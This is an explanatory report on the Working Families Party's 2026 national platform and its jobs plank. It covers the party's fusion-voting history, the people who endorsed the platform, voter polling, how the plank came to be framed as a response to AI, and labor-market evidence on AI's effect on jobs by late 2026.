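# The Working Families Party's 2026 plan to answer AI job losses with union jobs

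## What the Working Families Party launched in April 2026

The Working Families Party, a small left-wing party in the United States, launched a policy platform called the Working Families Guarantee on 21 April 2026, six months before the midterm elections to Congress. The platform contains five promises, on housing, health care, jobs, childcare and family leave. The jobs promise is a single line in *The Working Families Guarantee*, the web page that holds the full text: "A national jobs program to place workers in union jobs." A union job here means a job under a collective agreement between a union and the employer. Party leaders and part of the press presented this line as an answer to possible job losses from artificial intelligence, although the platform does not mention AI or set out a design for the program.

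### A party that works through Democrats

The party began in New York in 1998. Tabatha Abu El-Haj, a law professor at Drexel University who studied it for the think tank New America, traces it to a handful of midsize unions and community groups, whose leaders built on the work of the organizer Dan Cantor and the academic Joel Rogers. Cantor and Rogers' earlier party, the New Party, folded after it lost a Supreme Court case in which a win would have struck down every state ban on fusion voting, according to In These Times' *If the Left Wants to Win Elections, It Should Heed the Lessons*. The Working Families Party's founders chose New York because fusion voting was legal there.

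Fusion voting lets several parties nominate the same candidate, whose name appears on the ballot once for each party. Voters pick the line they prefer, and the candidate's votes on all lines are added together. A small party can therefore collect votes without taking them from the Democrat and helping the Republican win, which is the usual complaint about third parties in America. In 2024 the Democrat Josh Riley won New York's 19th congressional district by 7,997 votes and received 21,948 votes on the Working Families line. Conwright (2026), in *How the Working Families Party Can Promote Black Political Independence*, calls that line decisive. This is probably an overstatement, since most of those voters would presumably have chosen Riley as a Democrat if the Working Families line had not existed. The line does give the party a public count of its supporters, which it can use in bargaining.

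According to In These Times, the party initially fell about 5,000 votes short of the 50,000 it needed for its ballot line in its first election, and survived only because a hand recount found some 6,000 more. The party still has to win a minimum share of the vote at the top of the ticket to stay on later ballots, so it often backs Democrats whom its activists dislike. It endorsed Governor Andrew Cuomo for reelection in 2014. In the fall of 2026, the New York Working Families Party used *Build Power for Working People* (2026) to ask supporters to vote for Governor Kathy Hochul on the party's own line. Maurice Mitchell, the party's national director, told Conwright that "sometimes we endorse normies" to block a Republican.

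New York and Connecticut are the only two fusion states left, according to The American Prospect's *Working Families Party Goes National* (2026), so the party has to use a different method elsewhere. It works through primaries, the elections in which Democratic voters choose their nominee. It endorses one of the contenders, often early, then sends volunteers and helps run the campaign. The party began a national program of House and Senate endorsements in 2020 and now has organizations in 18 states. But most of the candidates it endorsed in 2025 were on the ballot in New York, out of a total of 766 counted in Independent Political Report's *Working Families Party Endorsed Nearly 800 Candidates in 2025 Elections* (2025).

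Randy Villegas, a House candidate in California's Central Valley, shows how the national version is supposed to work. Mitchell (2026) writes in *The Party of the Pissed Off Majority*, a memo from the eve of the November election, that Villegas was a local leader in the party, went through one of its trainings, won a school board seat with its backing and then ran for Congress with its advice. In New Jersey, party activist Analilia Mejia won a Democratic primary and then, a few days before the platform came out, won a special election for a suburban House seat by about 60 percent to 40.

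It is harder to say whether any of this moves the Democratic Party as a whole. Abu El-Haj credits the New York party with a leading part in the state's paid sick leave law, a tax increase on the wealthy and the repeal of harsh drug laws from the 1970s. The study relies heavily on interviews with the party's own leaders, staff and allies, so it may overstate the party's role, though Abu El-Haj also checked their accounts against other sources. The New Republic's *The Third Party That's Pushing the Democrats Left* (2026) points to Democratic presidential candidates who adopted positions the party had long held, such as free college, but says the cause is unclear. Abu El-Haj regards the ballot line as indispensable to what the party achieved in New York, and the party has no line to withhold in Maine or Colorado. A politician there who signs the Guarantee and then ignores it risks losing volunteers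 and perhaps facing a primary challenge, but nothing more immediate.

### The launch and the text

Working Families Power, the party's nonprofit sister organization, developed the platform over the previous year from research among working-class voters. Party members voted to adopt it on 20 April 2026, and Mitchell presented it the next day at a press conference in Washington with several House and Senate candidates. It was the party's first national platform. Mitchell told The New Republic that it set out for the first time how the party intended "to govern differently if given governing power."

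The text is very short and makes five promises. Under "A home you can afford", the party promises lower rents, mortgages and utility costs. It also promises "Guaranteed healthcare for all" and guaranteed low-cost childcare. The jobs promise appears between those two, under the heading "A good job to support your family". The promise of 12 weeks of family and medical leave is the only one that includes a number. To achieve these goals, the party proposes to "Tax the rich" and "Get big money out of politics".

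Reporters tended to add details to this outline. *The Working Families Party Wants Democrats to Embrace a Jobs Program* (2026), from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, which had the story first, described the health plank as a call for single-payer insurance, in which the government covers everyone. The New Republic described the tax as a levy on billionaires' wealth like the one Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed. Both readings are plausible, given who signed, but neither is in the text. The leave plank even omits the word "paid", though nearly everyone who wrote about it added the word. The party surely means paid leave, since Mitchell cites state paid-leave laws as precedents. Still, the omission is strange, because federal law has given many workers 12 weeks of unpaid leave since 1993.

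Published accounts count the platform's points differently because of the same looseness; the platform itself did not change between articles. Independent Political Report's *Working Families Party Unveils "Working Families Guarantee" National Policy Agenda* (2026) counts five proposals, which matches the five promises. NOTUS and Borosage (2026), in *A Compact With America*, both call it a six-point platform, but neither numbers the points. NOTUS's article covers the five promises and higher taxes on the wealthy but not money in politics, so the sixth point is most likely the tax. Counting both the tax and money in politics gives seven.

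A more important confusion about the jobs plank is between a job guarantee and a public jobs program. A *job guarantee*, as economists and campaigners use the term, is a standing legal right to a publicly funded job for anyone who wants one. A *public jobs program* is any government scheme that pays for jobs for people out of work, whether or not it is open to all. A city that hires 500 unemployed people for a year to repair parks has a public jobs program, but not a job guarantee unless any further applicant also has a right to be hired.

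The jobs plank is worded more weakly than a job guarantee, even though the platform's title includes the word "Guarantee". The party put "guaranteed" in front of health care and childcare but not the jobs program. However, the page closes with a call for "guaranteed universal programs", which could cover all five promises. Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026) discusses the plank as a job guarantee. The American Prospect reads it as a declaration of principle, a right to a well-paying job, and contrasts it with the more precise plank on leave.

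It is also unclear what it would mean to "place" workers in union jobs. The government could create the jobs and pay the wages, or an agency could train people and match them with unionized employers who are hiring anyway. The second would be an employment service, not a public jobs program. Most people who wrote about the plank assumed the first meaning, which is more likely given the size of the party's ambitions.

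About a week after the launch, the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the group of left-leaning Democrats in Congress, released a more cautious agenda of ten reforms, each of which polled at 60 percent or better. Borosage explains that the caucus left out what its chair, Greg Casar, calls the "flagship" reforms so that nearly every Democrat could accept the list. Borosage's summary of the agenda includes no jobs program. Casar also signed the Guarantee and, according to Borosage, sees the two efforts as complementary, with the agenda meant for the whole party and the Guarantee for its left.

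### Who signed it

An endorser, in what follows, is a politician who signed the Guarantee. The party's page had 33 of them in mid-May 2026, all Democrats.

| Group | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting senators | 3 | Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren (Massachusetts), Jeff Merkley (Oregon) |
| Sitting House members | 15 | Becca Balint (Vermont), Greg Casar (Texas), Maxwell Frost (Florida), Adelita Grijalva (Arizona), Val Hoyle (Oregon), Pramila Jayapal (Washington), Ro Khanna (California), Summer Lee (Pennsylvania), Analilia Mejia (New Jersey), Mark Pocan (Wisconsin), Ayanna Pressley (Massachusetts), Delia Ramirez (Illinois), Pat Ryan (New York), Rashida Tlaib (Michigan), Paul Tonko (New York) |
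| Candidates for the Senate | 3 | Charles Booker (Kentucky), Julie Gonzales (Colorado), Graham Platner (Maine) |
| Candidates for the House | 12 | Connie Chan, Angela Gonzales-Torres, Mai Vang and Randy Villegas (California), Amanda Hollowell (Georgia), Brad Lander and Antonio Reynoso (New York), William Lawrence and Donavan McKinney (Michigan), Chris Rabb (Pennsylvania), Adrian Vitus (Ohio), Robert White (District of Columbia) |

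Eighteen members is a little over 3 percent of Congress. The New Republic judged that even that many would have been impossible five years earlier. The number had not grown by 12 May, when Conwright gave the same figure The New Republic had reported in late April.

NOTUS names Bob Brooks, a firefighter turned union leader who was running for a House seat in eastern Pennsylvania, among the candidates who supported the platform, but the party's page does not list him. The Working Families Party's *WFP Endorses Bob Brooks for Congress in PA-07* (2026) announced the party's endorsement of him in March, before the platform was public. Brooks may have voiced support without signing, or NOTUS may have confused the party's endorsement of him with an endorsement by him of the platform. Without a signature, it is safer to describe him as a candidate the party backed.

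The two groups overlap less than one might expect. Mitchell's November memo names seven candidates to watch in competitive or Republican-leaning races, and only two of them, Villegas and Lawrence, were on the May list. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who ran on the party's line in New York, was not on the May list either. Some of these people may have signed later, but the party was willing to campaign for Democrats who had not. It did link some New York candidates to the Guarantee. The Working Families Party's June strategy memo, *Winning Our Agenda* (2026), presents Lander and Reynoso as leaders "committed to advancing the Working Families Guarantee."

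It is less clear what endorsers committed to by signing. They pledged to fight for the Guarantee, and Ramirez told NOTUS that its planks were a "litmus test for anyone who cares about working people," but the Guarantee had no bill behind it. A senator who wanted a permanent right to public employment and one who wanted a modest training scheme with union partners could both have signed in good conscience.

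### Where the AI label came from

A NOTUS headline described the platform as a jobs program "to Counter AI", and a Mother Jones headline described the party as riding an "Anti-AI Wave". The party's own page doesn't mention AI, robots or automation. There, the party blames billionaires, chief executives and the politicians they have bought.

The link between the jobs program and AI comes from what party leaders told reporters. NOTUS reported that fear of mass job losses from AI "helped lead" the party to include the program, and quoted Mitchell contrasting a "decidedly pro-robot" direction with one that favors people. In Mitchell's view, politicians were either captured by a "robot lobby" or ambivalent, while the public was angry about data centers and worried about both blue-collar and white-collar work. This is good evidence that the party wanted voters to connect the plank with AI, but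 weaker evidence about why the plank exists. Gonzales, arguing for the program in remarks that Mother Jones printed, complained about jobs moved overseas, wage cuts and union busting, which are older grievances than AI. The accounts in The American Prospect, The New Republic and Independent Political Report, like those by Borosage and Conwright, describe the jobs program without connecting it to AI.

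The party's interest in public jobs is also older than its interest in AI. In March 2021 it was a partner in the "Good Jobs for All" pledge of the Sunrise Movement (2021), a youth climate group. The pledge's eight original signers in Congress included Markey, Pressley and Tlaib, who all signed the Guarantee five years later. Senator Bernie Sanders signed the pledge but was not on the May list for the Guarantee. The case for public jobs was different in 2021. Common Dreams (2021) quoted Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman, another signer, on "millions of good union jobs" as a way to fight racism, inequality and climate change, and Sunrise's director, Varshini Prakash, argued that nobody in so rich a country should be out of work. The party now offers much the same remedy for a different problem, which suggests that nobody designed the plank with AI in mind, though a program that suits one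 kind of unemployment may suit another.

In December 2025, four months before the launch, the party took a stand on AI that had little to do with jobs. It invited people who were fighting data centers in their communities to run for office, according to Common Dreams' *Working Families Party Seeks Banner Year as Trump-Led GOP Appears Poised* (2025). Data centers house the computers that run AI systems, and opponents blame them for higher electricity bills and strained water supplies. Ravi Mangla, the party's press secretary, said that billionaires were getting richer from them while working people "see their electricity and water bills go through the roof." The party wanted candidates for the local offices that decide whether data centers are built. Lawrence, the Michigan endorser, later built a congressional campaign around the issue.

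The Guarantee includes nothing from that campaign, except perhaps the promise of lower utility costs under housing. Mangla complained to Mother Jones that centrist groups were telling Democrats to avoid taking positions on "guaranteed health care and AI regulations", but the Guarantee itself has a plank on health care and none on AI regulation. It would not limit data centers or regulate AI companies, and a tax on the rich would treat AI fortunes like any others. The platform is not anti-AI, though the public mood the party hoped to benefit from and some of Mitchell's rhetoric could fairly be called that. It is more defensible to say that worry about AI was one of several reasons the party put an older idea back in front of voters.

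### What the party left open

On its page, the party does not specify whether the program would be only for people who lose jobs to AI, such as a call center worker replaced by a chatbot, for everyone out of work, or also for people who have a job and want a better one. It does not give a wage or say how long a placement would last. It also does not name the agency that would run the program or specify whether the employer would be the federal government, a city, a nonprofit or a private company. NOTUS noted at the launch that the platform had no details on carrying out any of its policies beyond the call for higher taxes on the wealthy.

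The only hint about the kind of work came from Gonzales, a Senate candidate, who said the jobs would be in green infrastructure and health care. That fits the 2021 pledge and Mother Jones's comparison to the Green New Deal, the left's earlier plan to fight climate change through public investment and jobs. But this was Gonzales's interpretation, and the party did not put it in the text. When The New Republic asked whether a billionaire tax would cover all the new programs, Gonzales replied that a government able to spend billions on wars and immigration enforcement clearly had the means.

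A campaign platform doesn't need the detail of a bill. A short list is easy to remember, and its vagueness probably helped bring together 33 politicians from such different places. But the jobs plank is further from a worked-out policy than some of the others, which had existing models. Mitchell had no jobs program to cite when he told supporters, in an email quoted by Independent Political Report, that "none of this is pie in the sky." His examples were policies the party had already helped win in the states: paid leave in Connecticut and New Jersey, and wider access to childcare in New Mexico.

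## The voter research behind the platform

The party traces the Guarantee to several years of research on working-class voters. It says its sister organization, Working Families Power, polled these voters every quarter in 2025 to find policies "that would have majority support". The best published evidence for the jobs plank is a 2023 survey in which 69 percent of working-class voters backed a national job guarantee, a bigger promise than the one the party made in 2026. The results the party has published since cover its own image, voters' worry about AI and the kind of candidate they like, but not public jobs.

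### The 2023 survey

Working Families Power and the polling firm HIT Strategies surveyed more than 5,000 registered voters in August 2023 and published the results in September 2024. The researchers defined class by education, income and type of occupation, according to CT Examiner's *Understanding the Working Class* (2024), an article written from the party's side. Many pollsters count anyone without a college degree as working class, which puts the owner of several fast-food restaurants in the same group as the cashiers. By the researchers' measure, 63 percent of voters are working class, 20 percent are middle class and 11 percent are upper-middle or upper class.

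Only half of that 63 percent called themselves working class, according to Shahid's *What Does The Working Class Really Believe?*, a sympathetic summary of the study. In Pew Research Center's *Who Sees Themselves as Working Class?*, a similar share of adults, 60 percent, said the term describes them very or extremely well. The two groups are partly different people, though, because Pew's includes half of upper-income adults and only 57 percent of lower-income adults.

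The survey asked about a national guarantee of "stable, good-paying work" for anyone who needs it, Common Dreams reported. Among working-class voters, 69 percent completely or somewhat supported it, compared with 39 percent of upper-class voters. If middle-class voters answered like upper-class ones, about 59 percent of all voters were in favor, so the guarantee probably had majority support among voters overall, not just in the party's target group. The widest class gap in the survey was on the statement that workers "generally get the pay and benefits they deserve". Working-class voters disagreed by a margin of 36 points, while upper-class voters agreed by 21.

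The 69 percent figure is good evidence that the idea appeals to people, but it doesn't directly measure support for the jobs plank. The question was about providing work to everyone who needs it, which the plank doesn't do. It also didn't mention unions, and it was asked before most of the public worry about AI. A smaller program might poll better because it sounds cheaper, or worse because fewer people would expect to benefit.

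Majority support can't have been the party's only test, either. In the same survey, 63 percent of working-class voters supported free public college and 64 percent supported a public health program like Medicare for All, but of the two, only health care is in the Guarantee. Party officials told NOTUS that the party also used the research to find voters' most pressing needs and match policies to them, which leaves a lot of room for judgment.

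The researchers then sorted working-class voters into seven clusters by their values and political preferences. The table draws on Shahid's descriptions and the CT Examiner article. According to the article, most clusters outside Core MAGA and some suburban moderates favor left-wing economic policies.

| Cluster | Share of working class | Who they are | View of a job guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
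| Next Gen Left | 14% | Young, mostly renters, distant from the Democratic Party | For |
| Mainstream Liberals | 14% | Mostly women, middle-aged or older, loyal Democrats | For |
| Tuned Out Persuadables | 13% | Mostly women, low incomes, little interest in politics | Strongly for |
| Anti-Woke Traditionalists | 14% | Racially mixed, more men, socially conservative | For |
| Diverse Disaffected Conservatives | 13% | Young, mostly men, very low incomes, socially conservative | Probably for |
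| Secure Suburban Moderates | 14% | Mostly white, older, comfortable incomes | Among the least supportive |
| Core MAGA | 14% | Mostly white, male and older; three in four own homes | Little support |

The clusters show that support for a job guarantee extends beyond the left. Anti-Woke Traditionalists want conservative policies on gender and policing, and they also want the government to guarantee work. But they and the Tuned Out Persuadables both worry about people abusing government aid. A program that requires work might suit them better than cash aid, unless they came to see the work as pointless.

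Turnout is a bigger problem for the party. Core MAGA voters, who like a job guarantee least, vote at much higher rates than the other clusters. Of the Diverse Disaffected Conservatives, 29 percent said they had not voted in 2020. Shahid describes Mainstream Liberals as consistent voters, but the CT Examiner article describes them as less frequent ones. Either way, a job guarantee probably has less support among people who vote than among all registered voters.

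### The 2025 message test and the quarterly polls

The party's next published study tested messages. Dinkin, Gold and Chavez (2025) report in *Recent Polling* that the party surveyed 1,545 registered voters of all classes online in early 2025. Half read five messages attributed to the Democratic Party, and the other half read the same messages attributed to the Working Families Party. The design is sound because any difference between the halves should come from the name attached. Voters found the Working Families Party significantly more believable on two of the five messages, which were about the cost of basic necessities and the cost of housing.

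The researchers also tested four versions of a general statement of what the party stands for, each leaving out something potentially controversial, such as the mention of race or the line about defending basic rights like abortion. Each version got a high score from 40 or 41 percent of its readers. Dinkin and colleagues conclude that the controversial phrases do no harm. However, only about 390 people read each version, so the test could have missed a real difference of several points.

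Neither experiment included a jobs program. They showed that voters who know the party tend to like it (28 percent had a favorable view and 13 percent an unfavorable one), but that most voters don't know it well enough to have an opinion. The party's popularity among those who know it may help a candidate who runs on the Guarantee, but it isn't evidence that voters support any particular plank.

The quarterly polls of 2025 should matter most because they led directly to the platform. The Working Families Party describes the polls' purpose on its page but gives no sample sizes, questions or results. If any of the polls included a question about placing workers in union jobs, the party has a better figure than the 69 percent from 2023 and good reason to publish it.

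### The June 2026 poll on AI

Working Families Power polled working-class voters about AI in June 2026, two months after the launch, so the results can't have shaped the plank. The pollsters reached 2,511 registered voters, with extra interviews in swing districts. The New Republic, which had the results first, reports that the poll defined "working class" more strictly than the 2023 survey did, by also considering whether people owned a home and had savings. The percentages from the two surveys therefore describe somewhat different groups.

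Seventy-three percent of respondents were concerned that AI would lead to job losses in the United States, and 62 percent worried that it could affect their own job, their household's income or the jobs of people close to them. Majorities expected AI to hurt truck drivers, retail workers, office staff and creative workers, and pluralities expected it to hurt teachers and healthcare support workers.

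Free training or education for workers who lose jobs to AI had 84 percent support, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. Rules requiring companies to share the gains from AI through higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours had 79 percent. The least popular of these remedies, an unemployment fund paid for by a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, had 69 percent.

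Neither article reports a poll question about public jobs, union jobs or a job guarantee. The omission is odd because the organization behind the poll had just developed a jobs plank, though the pollsters may have asked and not released the answer. Mangla, the party's press secretary, told The New Republic that voters wanted "mass retraining" and benefits for laid-off workers. The Guarantee promises people a job, while retraining prepares them for jobs that may not exist.

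The poll doesn't show that voters prefer retraining, since respondents didn't have to choose between the two. Nearly everyone will approve of free training if no price is mentioned. Some of the other wording also encouraged agreement. Few respondents would reject the statement that AI should "work for working people, not just make billionaires richer", and the 73 percent who agreed with it had not endorsed any policy.

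### Fear for the country and fear for one's own job

Other pollsters have also found that most Americans expect AI to eliminate jobs. At the launch, Mother Jones cited Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alongside the jobs plank. Interviewers telephoned 1,397 randomly chosen adults in March, and 70 percent said AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025. The share was 81 percent among the youngest adults and 61 percent among Republicans, who were less pessimistic than Democrats.

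In June, Ipsos surveyed 1,533 people in or near the workforce for Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal advocacy group, using a panel recruited at random by address. Two-thirds thought AI would make work worse "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers", and 30 percent thought it would make work better, according to Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026). The question combines two complaints, so a worker who feared only the pressure would have picked the same answer as one who feared losing their job. Still, the result is close to the 73 percent in the party's poll, so the party's sponsorship probably did not inflate the general worry much.

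Pollsters can also find optimism by asking a different question. In a Milken Institute and Harris poll that Fortune (2026) covered in May, 69 percent of workers believed AI *can* create more opportunity than it eliminates, though a person can believe that and still expect job losses.

Answers about fear for one's own job depend far more on the question's wording. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that this fear rose seven points in a year on Gallup's question about technology in general. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) and Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) cover whole households. The Blue Rose paper is a set of online surveys by a firm that tests messages for Democrats.

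| Source | Who answered | The worry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Families Power, in The New Republic | Working-class voters | AI could affect own job, household income or jobs of people close to them | 62% |
| Blue Rose Research | Adults | They or a family member will lose a job to AI within a year | 56% |
| Reuters | Adults | AI could put them or someone in the household out of work | 53% |
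| Quinnipiac University | Employed adults | AI may make own job obsolete | 30% |
| Saad | Workers | Technology could make own job obsolete | 27% |
| Ipsos | Employed adults | Expect AI to replace own job | 6% |

The party's question is the broadest, and it also found the highest level of concern. Someone with a spouse, two grown children and a few close friends has a lot of jobs to worry about, and AI can "affect" a job without ending it. Mentioning AI also seems to add some worry. In the Blue Rose Research survey, 52 percent were concerned about a job loss in the family within a year, but 56 percent were concerned about one caused by AI. The second figure should not be larger, because every job lost to AI is also a job loss.

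Polls give mixed evidence on whether the working class feels most threatened. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 32 percent of white-collar workers were concerned about their own jobs, compared with 22 percent of blue-collar workers. But Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 10 percent of workers who earn less than $50,000 expect AI to replace them, twice the share among high earners. The share is 12 percent among Black workers and 4 percent among white workers. These are small groups within each survey, and the two questions differ, so neither result is conclusive.

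### Jobs or cash

Blue Rose Research, an organization outside the party, came closest to testing the plank's central idea in March 2026, when it asked 6,594 people what the government should prioritize to protect Americans from AI job losses. Fifty-four percent chose creating good-paying jobs for workers who lose theirs, 17 percent chose giving people money directly, and 15 percent wanted no intervention. Even among Trump voters, 51 percent chose creating jobs.

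This helps the party, which had chosen jobs while others were proposing cash payments, but it is less useful for designing the program. Voters who want the government to "ensure" new jobs might support tax breaks for private employers but oppose a federal payroll. The question also didn't mention unions or offer retraining as a choice.

The same survey asked who should pay for a program to protect workers from AI job losses. Forty-nine percent preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, and 27 percent preferred a tax on people with more than $50 million. The Guarantee's "Tax the rich" is closer to the less popular option, although people who prefer one of these taxes may also accept the other.

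*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the pro-technology think tank ITIF, attacks the voter research as a Democratic messaging document built on false choices. The criticism is fair for a question that had people choose between help for workers and incentives for tech companies "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Help for workers won by 58 percent to 20, as one would expect. The criticism is weaker for the choice between jobs and cash, which had an option for people who wanted neither. ITIF also complains that talk of an economy "rigged for the elite" primed people before they gave their views on AI. But the published question about a rigged economy comes from a December 2025 survey, three months before the questions about jobs.

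ITIF's argument is strongest on the sample advertisement at the end of the report. In it, a narrator warns that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, then promises a new job to anyone who loses one, along with income protection, health care and housing. Blue Rose found that populist videos like this one raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. The finding doesn't show whether the job offer, the other benefits or the alarming forecast produced the effect.

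### From agreement to votes

People can agree with a policy without caring much about it. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in importance, though it was rising faster than any other. The firm had people choose the most important issue from a list, which is a better test than asking whether they are concerned, because people can say they are concerned about every issue. The most effective AI message it tested on behalf of governors, about keeping humans in charge of important decisions, raised support by 1.9 percentage points, which could decide a close race, though most races have wider margins.

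The ranking dates from March, and public worry grew over the rest of the year. By October, eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting American workers, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) describes a jump in the share of adults who were very concerned that people who want work can't find it. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) covers a survey of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs. AI has probably risen in the ranking since March, but fear of it doesn't automatically help Democrats. The public had little confidence in either party to manage the technology, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

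The other weakness is how the polls handled cost. The 2023 question, as Common Dreams reported it, offered good jobs for everyone without mentioning a cost. When Blue Rose did mention one, it said tech companies would pay. According to NOTUS, Democratic leaders lost interest in federal jobs programs after Trump's first term partly because they were so expensive, so a poll that leaves out the expense doesn't test an objection that has already hurt the idea.

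The party's own polling suggests that many swing-district voters are wary of expensive new programs. In late July the Working Families Party (2026) surveyed 1,203 registered voters by text message in 18 toss-up House districts, with extra interviews in Michigan. Fifty-four percent said they would be more likely to support a candidate who "avoids broad new programs that could require higher taxes or deficits", and 38 percent said less likely. Medicare for All, which had a comfortable lead among working-class voters in 2023, made 47 percent more likely to support a candidate and 43 percent less likely. The two samples are different, so the wording can't explain the whole gap, but Democrats need swing districts to win a majority. The list of policies did not include a jobs program.

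To its credit, the party published these numbers. It can also point out that 51 percent of respondents were more likely to back a candidate who raises taxes on the wealthy and large corporations to pay for public services, while 37 percent were less likely. Voters who dislike "higher taxes" may be thinking of their own taxes. A poll can't show whether a tax on the rich could pay for a jobs program, because that depends on what the program would cost.

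Centrist groups such as Third Way read the polls as a reason for Democrats to moderate, while Jacobin's *Working-Class Social and Economic Attitudes* (2025), a separate left-wing study, calls for putting economic populism at the core of progressive appeals to workers. Mitchell's broader reply to doubters, given to The New Republic, is that the Guarantee's ideas are "really popular and not very controversial" anywhere except Capitol Hill. There is decent evidence that a job guarantee is popular, but the claim that it is uncontroversial is hard to reconcile with the opposition of Core MAGA voters or with its 39 percent support among the upper class.

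Mitchell also argued that people don't need to agree with a politician on everything but do need to believe in them. This is a better answer because it doesn't require the jobs plank to win votes by itself. In the July poll, voters preferred a candidate who stands firm on priorities over one who compromises with party leaders by 63 percent to 37, and an outsider who calls the system broken over an experienced official by 55 to 41. The wording of the second question favored the outsider, who was described as powered by small donors and volunteers, while the official was described as funded by businesses and party donors. The outsider still led 51 to 44 after voters heard the charge of being "too liberal". The Working Families Party memo is more cautious than Mitchell about policy, warning that the electorate "is not asking for maximal ideological signaling" and that some left-wing positions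 can outweigh voters' desire for change.

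## What AI had done to American jobs by late 2026

By late 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was lower than a year earlier, and layoffs were near historic lows. But researchers had found that employers were hiring fewer young people for office jobs that AI could partly do. Economists disagreed about how much of this decline AI had caused, and some good studies found no effect.

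### The official figures

Unemployment fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025, five months before the party launched the Guarantee, to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, of whom 1.9 million, or 28 percent, had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. Most of the fall was among people who had been jobless for less than five weeks, so those jobless for five weeks or more made up a larger share of the unemployed than a year earlier.

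The unemployment rate fell partly because fewer people were looking for work. Someone without a job counts as unemployed only if they have looked for one in the past four weeks. The labor force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by 1 million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The share of adults with a job has hardly changed since January, so by that measure the job market has changed little since the launch.

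Another 5.5 million people wanted a job but were not in the labor force. Only 328,000 of them had looked in the past year and then stopped because they believed there were no jobs for them. That is too few to explain much of the decline, and retirement and lower immigration probably matter more. Economists drew opposite conclusions from the November report. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000, but Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants work has it.

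Employers are mostly keeping the workers they have. In October they laid off 1 percent of their workers and hired at a rate of 3.4 percent, Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. Few layoffs protect people who have jobs, but slow hiring makes it hard to find a first one. Among college graduates aged 25 and over, unemployment fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent in a year, whereas one would expect it to rise if AI were putting large numbers of office workers out of work. But that figure leaves out most new graduates.

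### Office jobs that employers didn't add

Office employment looks worse than the economy as a whole. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) covers a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that works on retraining. The researchers calculated that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There are about 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million, or 4.5 percent, fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

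The researchers say the missing workers are people employers never hired, not people they laid off. A company can shrink without firing anyone by leaving jobs empty when people quit or retire. An insurer that loses 50 claims clerks a year and hires 30 will have 100 fewer clerks after five years, but the decline won't appear in layoff counts.

The 1.5 million figure doesn't measure unemployment, because someone who would have become a claims clerk in 2019 may now be a nurse or an electrician. It also assumes that office work would have kept growing at its old pace, which is optimistic when the labor force is shrinking. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes alongside AI.

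Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend and that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. It is hard to say which way these interests would bias the estimate, because a retraining group has a reason to find that workers need help, while AI companies have a reason to play down the harm.

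The report's evidence on beginners is more modest. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. If an industry's average were 20 percent, its share would now be between 18.4 and 19.4 percent. Beginners may also not qualify for some of those jobs. Fortune (2026) describes an analysis of more than a billion job ads by the accounting firm PwC, which found that entry-level jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI increasingly require skills that beginners lack.

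### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used them to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how far AI language models could take over an occupation's tasks. Bookkeeping clerks and receptionists have high exposure, and construction workers have low exposure.

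Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose by about 10 percent. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19 percent fewer young workers than they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

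By the same measure the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it is widening. Earlier versions of the study led with figures of 13 and then 16 percent, but the researchers calculated those differently, by adjusting for changes that affected whole firms, so 13, 16 and 19 percent should not be read as one trend.

Weak hiring is the cause here too. In the payroll data, young workers became less likely to quit or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Kaymak (2026) reached a similar conclusion for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people are taking longer to find new jobs, not because they are leaving their old ones faster.

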